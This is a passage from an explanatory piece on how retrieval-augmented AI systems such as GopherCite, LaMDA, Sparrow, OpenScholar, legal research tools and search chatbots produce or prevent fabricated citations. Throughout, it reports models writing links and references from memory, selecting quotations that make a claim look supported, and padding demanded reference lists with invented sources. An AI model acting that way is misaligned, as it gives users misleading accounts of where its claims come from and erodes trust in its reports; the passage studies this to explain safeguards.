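To rule out such differences, Menick and colleagues used constrained decoding, which means that the software blocks, at each step, every token that would lead outside an allowed set of outputs. Gopher has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and computes a probability $p(v)$ for each token $v$. If $A$ is the set of tokens that the software allows at this point, the new probabilities are

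$$\tilde p(v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{w\in A}p(w)} & \text{if } v\in A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Unlike in ordinary RAG, a blocked token has a probability of exactly zero, however strongly the weights favour it.

The allowed set depends on which part of the string the model is writing. The software tracks this with seven states and moves from one to the next when the model writes an opening or closing mark.

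| State | What the model may write next |
|---|---|
| Start | Anything |
| Inside the claim | Anything |
| After the claim | Only the mark that opens a title |
| Inside the title | Only the exact title of a document in its input |
| After the title | Only the mark that opens a quotation |
| Inside the quotation | A token that begins or continues a passage in the documents, or the mark that ends the quotation |
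| After the quotation | Anything, including a new claim |

Suppose a user asks when a mill closed, and a search returns a page titled "Harbour Mill" with the text "The mill closed in 1941 for repairs. It closed for good in 1962." (The page is a made-up example, and each word counts as one token.)

1. The model writes the claim without restriction. Its weights favour the wrong year, and it writes "In 1940."
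2. It has to name a document. The input holds only one, so the title can only be "Harbour Mill".
3. It starts the quotation with "The", which occurs in the text, and continues with "mill closed in".
4. For the next token, the model gives "1940" a probability of 0.60, "1941" a probability of 0.30 and the closing mark 0.05, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other words. Only "1941" continues the passage, so the software blocks everything except "1941" and the closing mark. Their probabilities become 0.30/0.35 ≈ 0.86 and 0.05/0.35 ≈ 0.14.
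5. The model writes "1941" and closes the quotation.

The reader now sees the claim "In 1940" next to a quotation that gives 1941. The constraint lets the reader spot the mistake but doesn't correct it.

If the model had claimed "In 1941", the same quotation would have seemed to confirm it. The page exists and contains every quoted word, yet the claim is misleading because the model ended the quotation before "for repairs" and left out the sentence about 1962. Some of the hand-written examples that Menick and colleagues used to start the training joined separate genuine passages with an ellipsis, which hid the text between them from the reader.

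GopherCite's model never had to write an address either. It wrote a title, and the software matched the title to its page. When Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite with Reddit answers that contained links, they used templates to combine the claim, title, quotation and address.

The protection depended on the code that enforced it. The researchers' constrained decoding was a prototype that lacked some features, so they still had to penalise wrong titles and inexact quotations during reinforcement learning.

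### Scores and abstention

Raters judged whether GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported. A plausible answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and a supported one had a quotation that was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The best version for each set of questions met both criteria for 80.0% of 115 factual questions from Natural Questions and 66.9% of 121 questions from ELI5. On Natural Questions, correct answers paired with paragraphs chosen by human annotators scored 83.5%. With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. The ELI5 questions were also easier to answer from sources than most, because the researchers kept only those whose top Reddit answer contained a link.

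Much of the quality came from choosing among many candidate answers. The best versions generated 64 candidates for each question from Natural Questions and 16 for each from ELI5, and a reward model picked one. When Menick and colleagues instead took the first answer from the model trained only on good examples, that answer met both criteria for 50.4% of the Natural Questions set and 36.4% of the ELI5 set.

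The reward model also let the system abstain. The language model always answered, but the software replaced the best candidate answer with "I don't know" if it scored below a threshold. With the threshold set so that GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% of those on ELI5 met both criteria.

Declining to answer also loses some good answers. Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, the full system gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. The more cautious system gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, and declines the other 30. Which is better depends on how much harm a bad answer does, and Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state that trade-off openly. The reward model's score was also a better guide to when to decline than the probability the language model gave its own answer.

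The raters and the reward model had access only to the claim and the evidence that the answering model had selected, not the whole page. They could detect a quotation that failed to support the claim, but not one that seemed to support it only because the next words were missing, so the misleading quotation about Harbour Mill would probably have passed.

### A genuine quotation can be useless

An exact quotation can still fail to support an answer, as one of the baselines in the tests shows. Menick and colleagues took correct answers from Natural Questions and paired each with a random sentence from the Wikipedia article that contained the answer. Every quotation was genuine, but only 3.5% of the pairs met both criteria. The figure was 19.1% with the article's first sentence and 51.3% with the sentence whose wording best matched the question and answer.

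They also tested Gopher without any further training, giving it only examples in the prompt, and applied the constraint to its quotations. On ELI5, 20.7% of its answers met both criteria. In another version, the prompted model wrote only the answer, and software looked for the passage on the page that overlapped most with it. This version scored 42.1%. The constraint can make a model quote accurately, but choosing a quotation that backs the claim is a separate skill, and a simple word-matching program did better at it than the untrained model. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the answers also differed and the score counts plausibility as well as support.)

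The trained model made such mistakes too. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite answered 17 March 1977 and quoted verses that contain no date. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page with the same claim. Raters found the second answer supported but not plausible, because it repeats the question instead of explaining anything.

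### The claim comes before the quotation

GopherCite writes the claim before it chooses the evidence. In probabilities, with $c$ for the documents in the model's input:

$$P(\text{claim, evidence}\mid\text{question},c)=P(\text{claim}\mid\text{question},c)\;P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim, question},c)$$

The first factor includes the documents, so the model can read the answer from them and then quote the relevant line. It can also produce the claim from memory and then look for a passage that matches it, which would make the quotation a post-rationalised citation, but the finished string looks the same in both cases.

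Menick and colleagues write that their method does not try to guarantee that the evidence faithfully describes why the model made the claim. Some of their training data even paired answers with evidence chosen afterwards. To get the first examples for ELI5, they had Gopher write an answer with the page in its input, and a program then attached the most similar passage from that page.

WebGPT collects extracts before it writes an answer. In the answering phase, the model receives only the question and those extracts. This makes the answer more likely to draw on the extracts, though the model could still write parts of it from memory.

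### Supported but untrue

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When raters saw the quotations, they judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. When they saw only the claims from the same answers, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged 22.2% both truthful and informative. Gopher without retrieval scored 21.2% on the second measure, so quoting sources made almost no difference to truthfulness.

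GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan from a page about the drink. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported, although they could tell that the claims were not literally true.

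The format contributes to the problem because GopherCite has to quote something, and hardly anybody has published a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. It did better on the belief that people use only 10% of their brains, because articles debunk it. For many other misconceptions, the documents contain the false or figurative statement but no correction.

On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers fell from 31.0% for Gopher alone to 22.4% for GopherCite, while the share of informative answers rose from 82.2% to 96.9%. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so part of the fall probably comes from GopherCite attempting questions that Gopher had avoided.

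WebGPT did better on the same questions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, above every version of GPT-3 that Nakano and colleagues tested. They attributed this to Bing's filtering and to their instructions to prefer reliable sources, whereas GopherCite passed along whatever Google returned. But the two teams used different raters and procedures, so the scores are not directly comparable.

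### Who wrote the source in LaMDA and Sparrow?

Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, from the same period, also searched the web and showed sources. In LaMDA, the model wrote the displayed web address, while in Sparrow, the software supplied the evidence.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained *LaMDA*, a conversational model with up to 137 billion parameters, to look things up. The model first drafts a reply. It then writes either a query to a set of tools or a message to the user, and the first word of its output determines where the output goes. The search tool returns short snippets of text, with URLs for those from the open web. The model can search several times, up to a limit, before it replies.

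To create training examples, crowdworkers used the same tools to correct LaMDA's drafts. When they relied on a web page, they typed its address into the reply, either at the end or attached to particular words. The researchers then trained the model to produce such replies. LaMDA therefore generates the addresses in its replies the same way it generates the rest of the text.

A user asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. In its draft, LaMDA wrote that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which is implausible, since Miró had been active since 1918 and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. The model searched for the two names and got snippets from an Australian gallery's collection. Its final reply left out Miró, mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and gave the address of the page, including the record number 8774.

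That number is as arbitrary as a newspaper's article number. The model got it right because it copied the address correctly from its input. In Thoppilan and colleagues' description, a message that starts with the word for the user goes to the user, and no software compares its addresses with those the tool returned. A copying error, or an address completed from the weights, could therefore reach the user.

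Their results do not show how often this happened. They report a "citation accuracy" of 65%, defined as the share of replies that cite the addresses of their sources, among all replies that make claims about the world beyond well-known facts. This mainly measures how often the model gave an address when it should have. Groundedness, which was 73.2%, measures how often known sources could back the claims in a reply. Neither measure tests whether an address led to a page. Menick and colleagues also object that LaMDA shows the user only an address, so the user has to find the relevant passage.

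Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, took a different approach with Sparrow, a dialogue agent built on a 70-billion-parameter model. They format a conversation as a script with four roles. The model writes the search query and the agent's reply, but software writes the search result. The software sends the query to Google, fetches the pages and cuts out up to 500 characters around the snippet that Google returned. This fragment goes into the model's input, and the interface also shows it next to the reply as evidence.

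Sparrow's model does not write its quotations, so it needs no constrained decoding for them, but it also cannot pick the sentence that best supports its reply. To compensate, the best-performing version generates four replies without evidence and up to four with different fragments, and reward models choose among them. When this version gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. That is close to GopherCite's scores, though the questions and raters differed.

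| System | What the model writes | Where the displayed source comes from |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | A link number and a passage to look up | Software stores the title, domain and extract of a fetched page |
| GopherCite | A title and a quotation | The model, restricted at each token to titles and text in the fetched documents |
| LaMDA | A reply that includes an address | The model, which has the address in its input but can depart from it |
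| Sparrow | A search query and a reply | Software displays a fragment of a fetched page |

WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow prevent invented sources only in the displayed reference. GopherCite's constraint allows any token inside the claim, and WebGPT's answers and Sparrow's replies can also include words that aren't in the fetched pages. A model could therefore still write a web address from memory in the text of its answer, next to a genuine reference.

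## When does a known corpus rule out fabricated links?

A known corpus rules out fabricated links if the software prints every link from its own records and every record describes a real document. The model can then choose only from those records, though it may still choose the wrong one.

### The argument

Suppose the software has retrieved $k$ documents for a question and holds their addresses in a numbered list, $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_k$. The model reads the documents with their numbers. To cite one, it outputs a number $i$, and the software prints

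$$\text{link}(i)=\begin{cases}u_i & \text{if } 1\le i\le k\\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the number is on the list, the reader sees an address the software received; otherwise, the reader sees none. Every printed link therefore comes from the retrieved set.

This argument holds for any model, good or bad, and even for a program that picks numbers at random, because it doesn't depend on any probability. A model that instead copies addresses from its input can always get one wrong, and better training only makes this rarer.

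We can infer very little about the cited page from this argument. Suppose $u_1$ is a museum's page on a hoard of Roman coins and $u_2$ is the page with its opening hours. If the model writes that the hoard held 340 silver coins and cites number 2, the reader gets a real link to the opening hours. If it cites number 1, the page may give a different figure, or may give 340 and be wrong. The museum may also have deleted the page since the software fetched it.

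### Four conditions

Let $P$ be the set of links the reader sees, $R$ the retrieved set, $C$ the addresses in the corpus, and $E$ the addresses of documents that exist or once existed. Fabricated links are impossible if

$$P\subseteq R\subseteq C\subseteq E$$

where $\subseteq$ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. For an actual product, this comes down to four conditions.

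The software has to retrieve something for the current question. If the search times out, the list of sources is empty and the reader gets an answer without links, which is unhelpful but not false. But if the developer has added a fallback that asks the model for references whenever a search fails, those references come from memory and may be invented. The software can also keep using an old list. Suppose a user asks about Roman coins and then about flood insurance. If the second search fails and source number 1 is still the museum page from the first search, the answer cites a page about coins for a claim about insurance.

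The addresses on the list have to come from software too. Suppose a developer uses a second model to shorten the search results, and that model rewrites `/collections/coins/4417` as `/collections/coins/4471`. The software stores the wrong address as $u_1$ and prints it every time the answer cites number 1. A cruder version of this failure occurs when a model numbers the citations in its answer and then writes the bibliography itself. The result looks like the output of a RAG system, but the software has no stored list that the numbers refer to.

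The model must also have no other way to show the reader a link. Otherwise, it may cite the museum correctly by number and then add "see also" and an invented address made up of the museum's domain and `/research/coin-hoards-2021`. Many chat interfaces turn any text that looks like an address into a clickable link, so the reader sees two links and cannot tell which one the software supplied. WebGPT and GopherCite had this gap in the text of their answers. Software can close it by deleting every address that is not on the list, but that won't catch references in words, such as an author's name and a year.

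Finally, the records in the corpus have to describe real documents. A library catalogue might create records automatically from the reference lists of articles. If one article cites *Coin Hoards of the Lower Severn*, a book that a chatbot invented, the catalogue creates a record for it. A search returns the record, the model cites it, and the software prints the record's address. Testing whether the link opens would not reveal that the book doesn't exist, because the catalogue has a page for it.

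A product that searches the open web can satisfy the first three conditions. Rao and colleagues suggest that one commercial research agent may restrict its links to pages it has visited, though they could not check this from outside. The last condition is harder to meet on the web because a search index contains addresses nobody has verified, whereas the operator of a known corpus can check its records in advance.

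### OpenScholar

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind for scientific literature. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that *Nature* had accepted the paper. The system's main store holds 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word blocks, each with its paper's title attached.

For each question, the software takes the 100 closest passages from this store. It also queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and runs a web search restricted to academic sites. These two live searches don't draw on a fixed corpus, but the software still receives the records, so the argument applies to them too. A second model then ranks the passages by relevance. The software keeps at most three per paper and passes the best five or ten to the language model.

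The language model writes a draft with reference numbers for these passages. It then writes up to three comments on the draft, such as a note that a topic is missing, and revises it, sometimes after another search. Finally, it checks whether the passages support each statement that needs a source and adds any missing citations.

Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two Llama models to answer without retrieval and list the titles of the papers they used, then checked whether those papers existed.

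| System | Papers cited per answer, computer science | Non-existent | Papers cited per answer, biomedicine | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 8 billion parameters | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |
| GPT-4o from memory | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters, from memory | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, from memory | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |

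(The paper's abstract gives a range of 78 to 90% for GPT-4o, which does not match the 94.8% in its own results.)

OpenScholar invented no references, as expected of a system that cites only from a known corpus. This result mainly confirms that the software worked as designed. It is weak evidence about the model, which was trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama that invented more than 90% of its references without retrieval. The comparison with GPT-4o, which could not search, shows how much difference retrieval makes, but not how OpenScholar compares with a chatbot that searches the web.

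Support was much weaker than existence. Asai and colleagues measured it in two ways. Recall $r$ is the share of statements needing a source that have citations which back them, and precision $p$ is the share of citations that are relevant and necessary. They combined the two into one score,

$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

which is 100% only if both are perfect. The 8-billion-parameter OpenScholar scored between 42.8% and 56.8% on four sets of questions that required several papers. This may be somewhat too low, because the test judges each sentence separately and a citation in the next sentence often covers it. Even so, a system with no invented papers was still far from full support.

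The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the ranking step, the score on computer science questions fell from 47.9% to 28.2%. The software would still have printed only retrieved papers, but less useful ones. GPT-4o scored 0.1% on these questions from memory and 31.1% when given passages from the same store, without OpenScholar's other steps.

An older comparison of finished products suggests the same thing. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, 2024) gave six chatbots ten medical prompts and requested ten references for each prompt. The score combined six bibliographic details with the reference's relevance, and higher scores were worse. Elicit and SciSpace, which search academic literature, scored 1. Perplexity, a general search product, scored 7, and ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot both scored 11.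 Google's Bard produced no references.

That result fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. The score mixes invented references with real ones that have a wrong detail or are off topic, and irrelevance was the most common fault. All of these products have also changed since then.

### Legal research tools

Legal databases come close to an ideal known corpus because publishers have collected and numbered court decisions for generations. The two largest American providers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), have built AI research tools on their databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

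Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools in spring 2024 on 202 preregistered questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. A second grader independently checked 48 of the answers, and the two grades agreed 85.4% of the time.

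Their definition of a hallucination covers much more than invented sources. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the question or gave no source for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
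| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | More than 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working from memory. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own editors, so it often had nothing suitable to cite. Its full answers were about as likely to be hallucinated as accurate.

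These rates do not show how many authorities the tools invented, because the definition covers both invented cases and real ones that are misdescribed. Nearly all the errors appear to be misdescriptions. Magesh and colleagues published 20 examples of hallucinated answers with explanations, and none of the explanations identifies a case that does not exist. The closest example is an answer in which Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of a real federal bankruptcy rule. The claim probably came from a 1996 court decision that the tool had retrieved.

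Most of the other examples involve real decisions that the tools got wrong. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the state's supreme court struck that law down. When the researchers asked it for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision by a different judge.

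Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinated answers by likely cause, and some had more than one. For Lexis+ AI, 47% involved a search that missed the most relevant sources, and 38% involved a document that did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong court or had been overruled. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning about the retrieved text (61%). All of these errors can still occur when the model is given a numbered list of real cases.

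One possible exception comes from a 2024 study in which Lexis+ AI reportedly cited a case decided in 2025. Magesh and colleagues mention this study, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). No such case could have existed yet, but the tool may have given a real case the wrong date. If it did invent the case, it most likely did so in the text of the answer, which the model writes freely.

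LexisNexis's promise covers only citations with links. VentureBeat's *Stanford study finds AI legal research tools prone to hallucinations* reported that the company responded to the study by saying it was not promising perfection, only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues accept that the links lead to real legal documents, but they object that this standard is too low, because a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet it.

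The researchers also describe how a safeguard on citations may have made some answers worse. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the text and omits cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. The false statement would then stay in the answer without the citation that could have shown readers it was wrong. Any system that omits rejected citations can have this problem unless it also removes or marks the sentences they were meant to support.

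Both companies disputed the results and said their own tests showed lower error rates. They have also released new products since 2024, so the figures may no longer apply. But similar errors still occur. In *U.S. v. Farris* (2026), a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over a brief that his staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. LLRX quotes the court's finding that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations. A model can also write quotations from memory, unless software checks them against the source, as GopherCite's did.

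### Invented references inside real papers

The last of the four conditions, that the records describe real documents, is becoming harder to assume in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 in four large collections contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. The collections are arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints (papers posted before peer review), and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

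They did not identify these references one by one. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in two large databases, then looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some titles fail such a search for innocent reasons, such as a formatting error or an obscure journal. That share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to language models:

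$$\text{invented share}\approx\text{unmatched share now}-\text{unmatched share before language models}$$

By August 2025, the difference was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The total for the year assumes that the trend continued through December.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares this study with one in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues (2026), which found a far lower rate. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2025, about one paper in 458 contained at least one. The PubMed Central articles in Zhao and colleagues' sample have 51 references on average, so a rate of 0.27% would mean about one invented reference for every seven papers.

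The two estimates differ by a factor of several dozen, probably in part because of their methods. A study that identifies individual fabricated references will miss the doubtful ones, while a rise in unmatched titles can include anything else that changed after 2022, such as more citations of sources that the databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues consider their own figure conservative, because their method counts a real title with invented authors as valid. The true number is uncertain, but the studies agree that fabricated references are increasing. Topaz and colleagues found one in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and in 1 of every 277 in early 2026.

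Smaller studies that verified references individually also found an increase. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

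An invented reference in a real paper can reach the reader even if the software prints every link correctly. Suppose a retrieved passage contains the sentence "Okafor (2023) found the same effect in twelve trials", and Okafor's paper does not exist. The model repeats the sentence and cites the passage. The link leads to the retrieved paper, which is real and contains the sentence, so a check of the citation would find nothing wrong even though the reader has been told about trials that never took place.

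Limiting the corpus to peer-reviewed work would not keep out invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Only the most influential tenth of biomedical journals had a clearly lower rate of invented references. These were also spread thinly over many papers, so removing a few bad papers from a corpus would leave most of those references.

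Invented works can also get their own database records. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) warns that authors may copy such entries from a database they trust. A corpus limited to documents with full text, or at least an abstract, would exclude most of these entries. OpenScholar in effect has this limit, because it can only retrieve passages of text and a bare reference has none.

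A corpus that accepts bare bibliographic records has no such protection, and looking up a title may not expose a fake one. In their checks, Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented paper would pass that test if enough authors had copied the citation.

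## How can a system that searches the web still write a link from memory?

A search-augmented model writes the text of its answer freely, so it can type a web address from memory whether or not it has searched. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have software that adds links to the answer, pointing to the retrieved pages. Their promises to developers cover these links but not other addresses that the model types. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, which covered products such as ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, reported that generative search tools fabricated links.

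Software adds an attached link using the address in its record of the search. The model writes a typed link token by token as part of its text, and it may copy a retrieved address correctly or write one from memory.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a museum bought a hoard of Roman coins, and wants three links.

1. The model either requests a search or starts to answer. If it answers straight away, any link it gives comes from memory.
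2. If it searches, it writes a query, and software returns addresses, titles and extracts. The search may fail, or the results may be about other hoards. The model can still type an address for the page it was looking for.
3. The model may open pages and search again. In a long task, software may cut earlier results to save space, or another model may summarise them, and an address can get lost or altered along the way.
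4. The model writes the answer, and software attaches links to some passages. The model can also type addresses itself. If it found only two suitable pages, it may type a third address from memory to satisfy the user.
5. The interface displays the answer. If it makes typed addresses clickable, they may look just like the attached links.

### What the three companies promise

OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes a response that contains a record of the model's actions, such as searching or opening a page, and an answer with a list of annotations. Each annotation contains a source's address and title and the citation's position in the text. By default, the answer includes citations for addresses "found in the web search results", and developers must display them as clickable links. Developers can also request a list of all the addresses the model consulted, which is often longer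 than the list of citations.

OpenAI does not mention any check on other addresses in the text. For example, a developer can limit a search to a few medical websites, but the filter applies to the search results, so it presumably does not stop the model from writing the address of a Reddit thread.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature for citing documents that the developer supplies. Software splits each document into sentences. The model writes its citations in a fixed internal format, and the software converts them into pointers and copies the quoted text from the document. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the model answers that the grass is green, its citation points to characters 0 to 20 of document 0, which contain the first sentence.

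In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic wrote that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents." This is much like the numbered list of a known corpus, where the model picks an entry and the software prints it. The guarantee does not ensure that every claim has a citation, and it does not cover web addresses in the rest of the text.

Citations are always switched on in Anthropic's *Web search tool*. Each one contains the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text. Anthropic does not count any of this as tokens written by the model, which suggests that software fills it in rather than the model.

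However, this protection depends on the product. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running AI agents, does not support the citations feature for documents. Its web search is on by default but, according to Anthropic, lacks the citations setting. An agent built on the service would presumably have to write any links in its report itself.

Google offers search as a tool for its Gemini models. Its software returns a numbered list of web sources and a second list that matches parts of the answer to them. In Google's example, the second list matches characters 86 to 210 of an answer about a Spanish victory to sources 0 and 1. Developers can use these lists to build clickable citations. Google Cloud defines the sources as references retrieved by the search, so each address on the list should be one the software received. Google also describes the answer as "grounded in the search results",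 but this claim is about the answer's content and does not rule out other addresses in the text.

### Signs of typed links

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, compared about 14,000 chatbot answers with the search logs behind them. The answers were written in March and April 2025 by 11 search-augmented models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity on LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to the same question. Among the links that OpenAI's GPT-4o models cited, 7% did not appear in the logs. The researchers suggest that either OpenAI had left some visited pages out of the logs or the model had cited from memory.

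Gemini and, less often, Perplexity's Sonar models also wrote reference numbers that matched no source. This does less harm than a fabricated link, because a reader who looks for source 13 and finds nothing knows that something is wrong.

The failed links in Rao and colleagues' data also suggest that models write addresses from memory. Search indexes contain some dead pages, so if a model's failed links came from a search, the Wayback Machine should have copies of some of them. But it had no copies of the failed links from four OpenAI search models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions). These models' failure rates imply about 109 failed links in total. If each link had even a one in ten chance of being a dead page with an archived copy, the chance of finding no copies would be about one in 100,000 ($0.9^{109}\approx0.00001$).

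Another possible reason is that OpenAI's search tool removed dead pages before the model saw them. In that case, the failed links would have come from somewhere else, such as the model's memory or faulty addresses in the index. Rao and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with addresses that are not based on search results, but they could not confirm this from outside the system.

Neither study shows why a model wrote a particular address. Several reasons are plausible, and some have better evidence than others.

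### The model does not search

A model with a search tool does not always use it. OpenAI lets the model decide whether to search unless the developer requires it. Google's model also assesses whether a search could improve the answer. In an older version of Google's tool, developers could set a threshold for this decision. Google warned that if a prompt scored below the threshold, the model might answer without grounding its response in a search.

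Strauss and colleagues found no recorded page visit for 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's, although search was available for all of them. Some of these answers may have involved a search that is missing from the log. But Amani and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-5.3-chat also often skip searches.

Many of these answers may contain no links. Strauss and colleagues counted a link as a citation only if it also appeared in the search log, so an answer without a logged search has no citations, even if it contains links. Their figures therefore show that models often answer without searching, but not how often those answers contain links from memory.

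Requiring a search only partly solves the problem. A model might search for the museum's coin hoard, cite the right page, and then, without searching for the law on buried treasure, add a link to it from memory. The same can happen later in a conversation if the user asks for a link to something the model mentioned earlier and the model replies without a new search.

### The search finds nothing useful

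A model that has searched without success should admit it. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, tested whether models do this. They gave each model a question and five retrieved Wikipedia passages, and told it to reply "unanswerable" if it could not find the answer in them. For 32% of the questions from Natural Questions, none of the five passages contained the answer. On those questions, the models responded as follows:

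| Model | Replied "unanswerable" | Gave the correct answer anyway | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 52.4% | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.1% | 2.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion parameters | 28.8% | 3.5% | 67.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 17.4% | 2.9% | 79.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.8% | 1.4% | 95.8% |

GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer in 53.9% of these cases. They make up 32% of the questions, so failed retrieval led to a wrong answer for about 17% of the whole set. Gemma did best in the table, but partly because it abstained too readily. It also replied "unanswerable" to 28.6% of the questions whose answers were in the passages.

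The correct answers in the third column probably came from the models' weights, since the passages did not contain them. This happened more often on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where GPT-4o mini correctly answered 8.1% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. The 2020 RAG system of Lewis and colleagues also answered some questions correctly when the answer was not in the passages.

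The wrong answers are harder to trace because they could come from memory or from an irrelevant passage. When a model was asked to name the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, it answered Yuval Katzenelson, an Israeli teenager whom a retrieved passage called a "first prize winner" in 2012.

Related but unhelpful passages also made the models less likely to abstain. Park and Lee took the questions that a model had correctly called unanswerable and added one more passage. GPT-4o mini still called the question unanswerable 92.9% of the time when the new passage was random, but only 84.6% of the time when it closely resembled the question without answering it. This matters for web search because a failed search usually returns pages on the right topic that lack the needed fact.

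In these experiments, models from 2024 or earlier were asked for answers, not links. It is therefore only a hypothesis that a model would write a link from memory in the same situation, but it seems likely because the model would face a similar choice between reporting that it found nothing and writing something plausible.

Technical failures can have the same effect. When Anthropic's search tool hits an error, such as exceeding a request limit, the system still returns a response with a success code. An application that only checks for failed requests would then show the user an answer written without the search results.

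### The user or developer demands sources

Suppose a user insists on ten references but the search finds only six suitable pages. The model could search again, explain that it found only six, or write the other four references from memory. Two of those four might not exist, even though the search had worked.

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) tested how such demands affect references. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, using prompts with stricter or looser citation requirements. Software then looked up each reference in three scholarly databases. References were more often invalid or inconsistent when the requirements were stricter. When the prompt set no such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims instead of fabricating citations.

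This is the most direct evidence that a demand for sources can itself cause fabrication, but it is limited. With 36 documents, each system wrote only nine on average. The count includes references with inconsistent details as well as invented ones, and it covers academic references, not web links. Still, the result fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that test scoring encourages models to guess. A model that tends to guess would probably fill a list of ten references even if it had found only six.

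Developers can cause a similar problem through the format they request. Many applications need the answer as JSON, a format for structured data with named fields. Anthropic advises against prompts that ask for only JSON, because the response may then contain few or no attached citations. If the JSON includes a "source address" field, the model will probably write the address itself. The application then displays it as if it came from the search, although no software took it from a record.

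### The model miscopies an address

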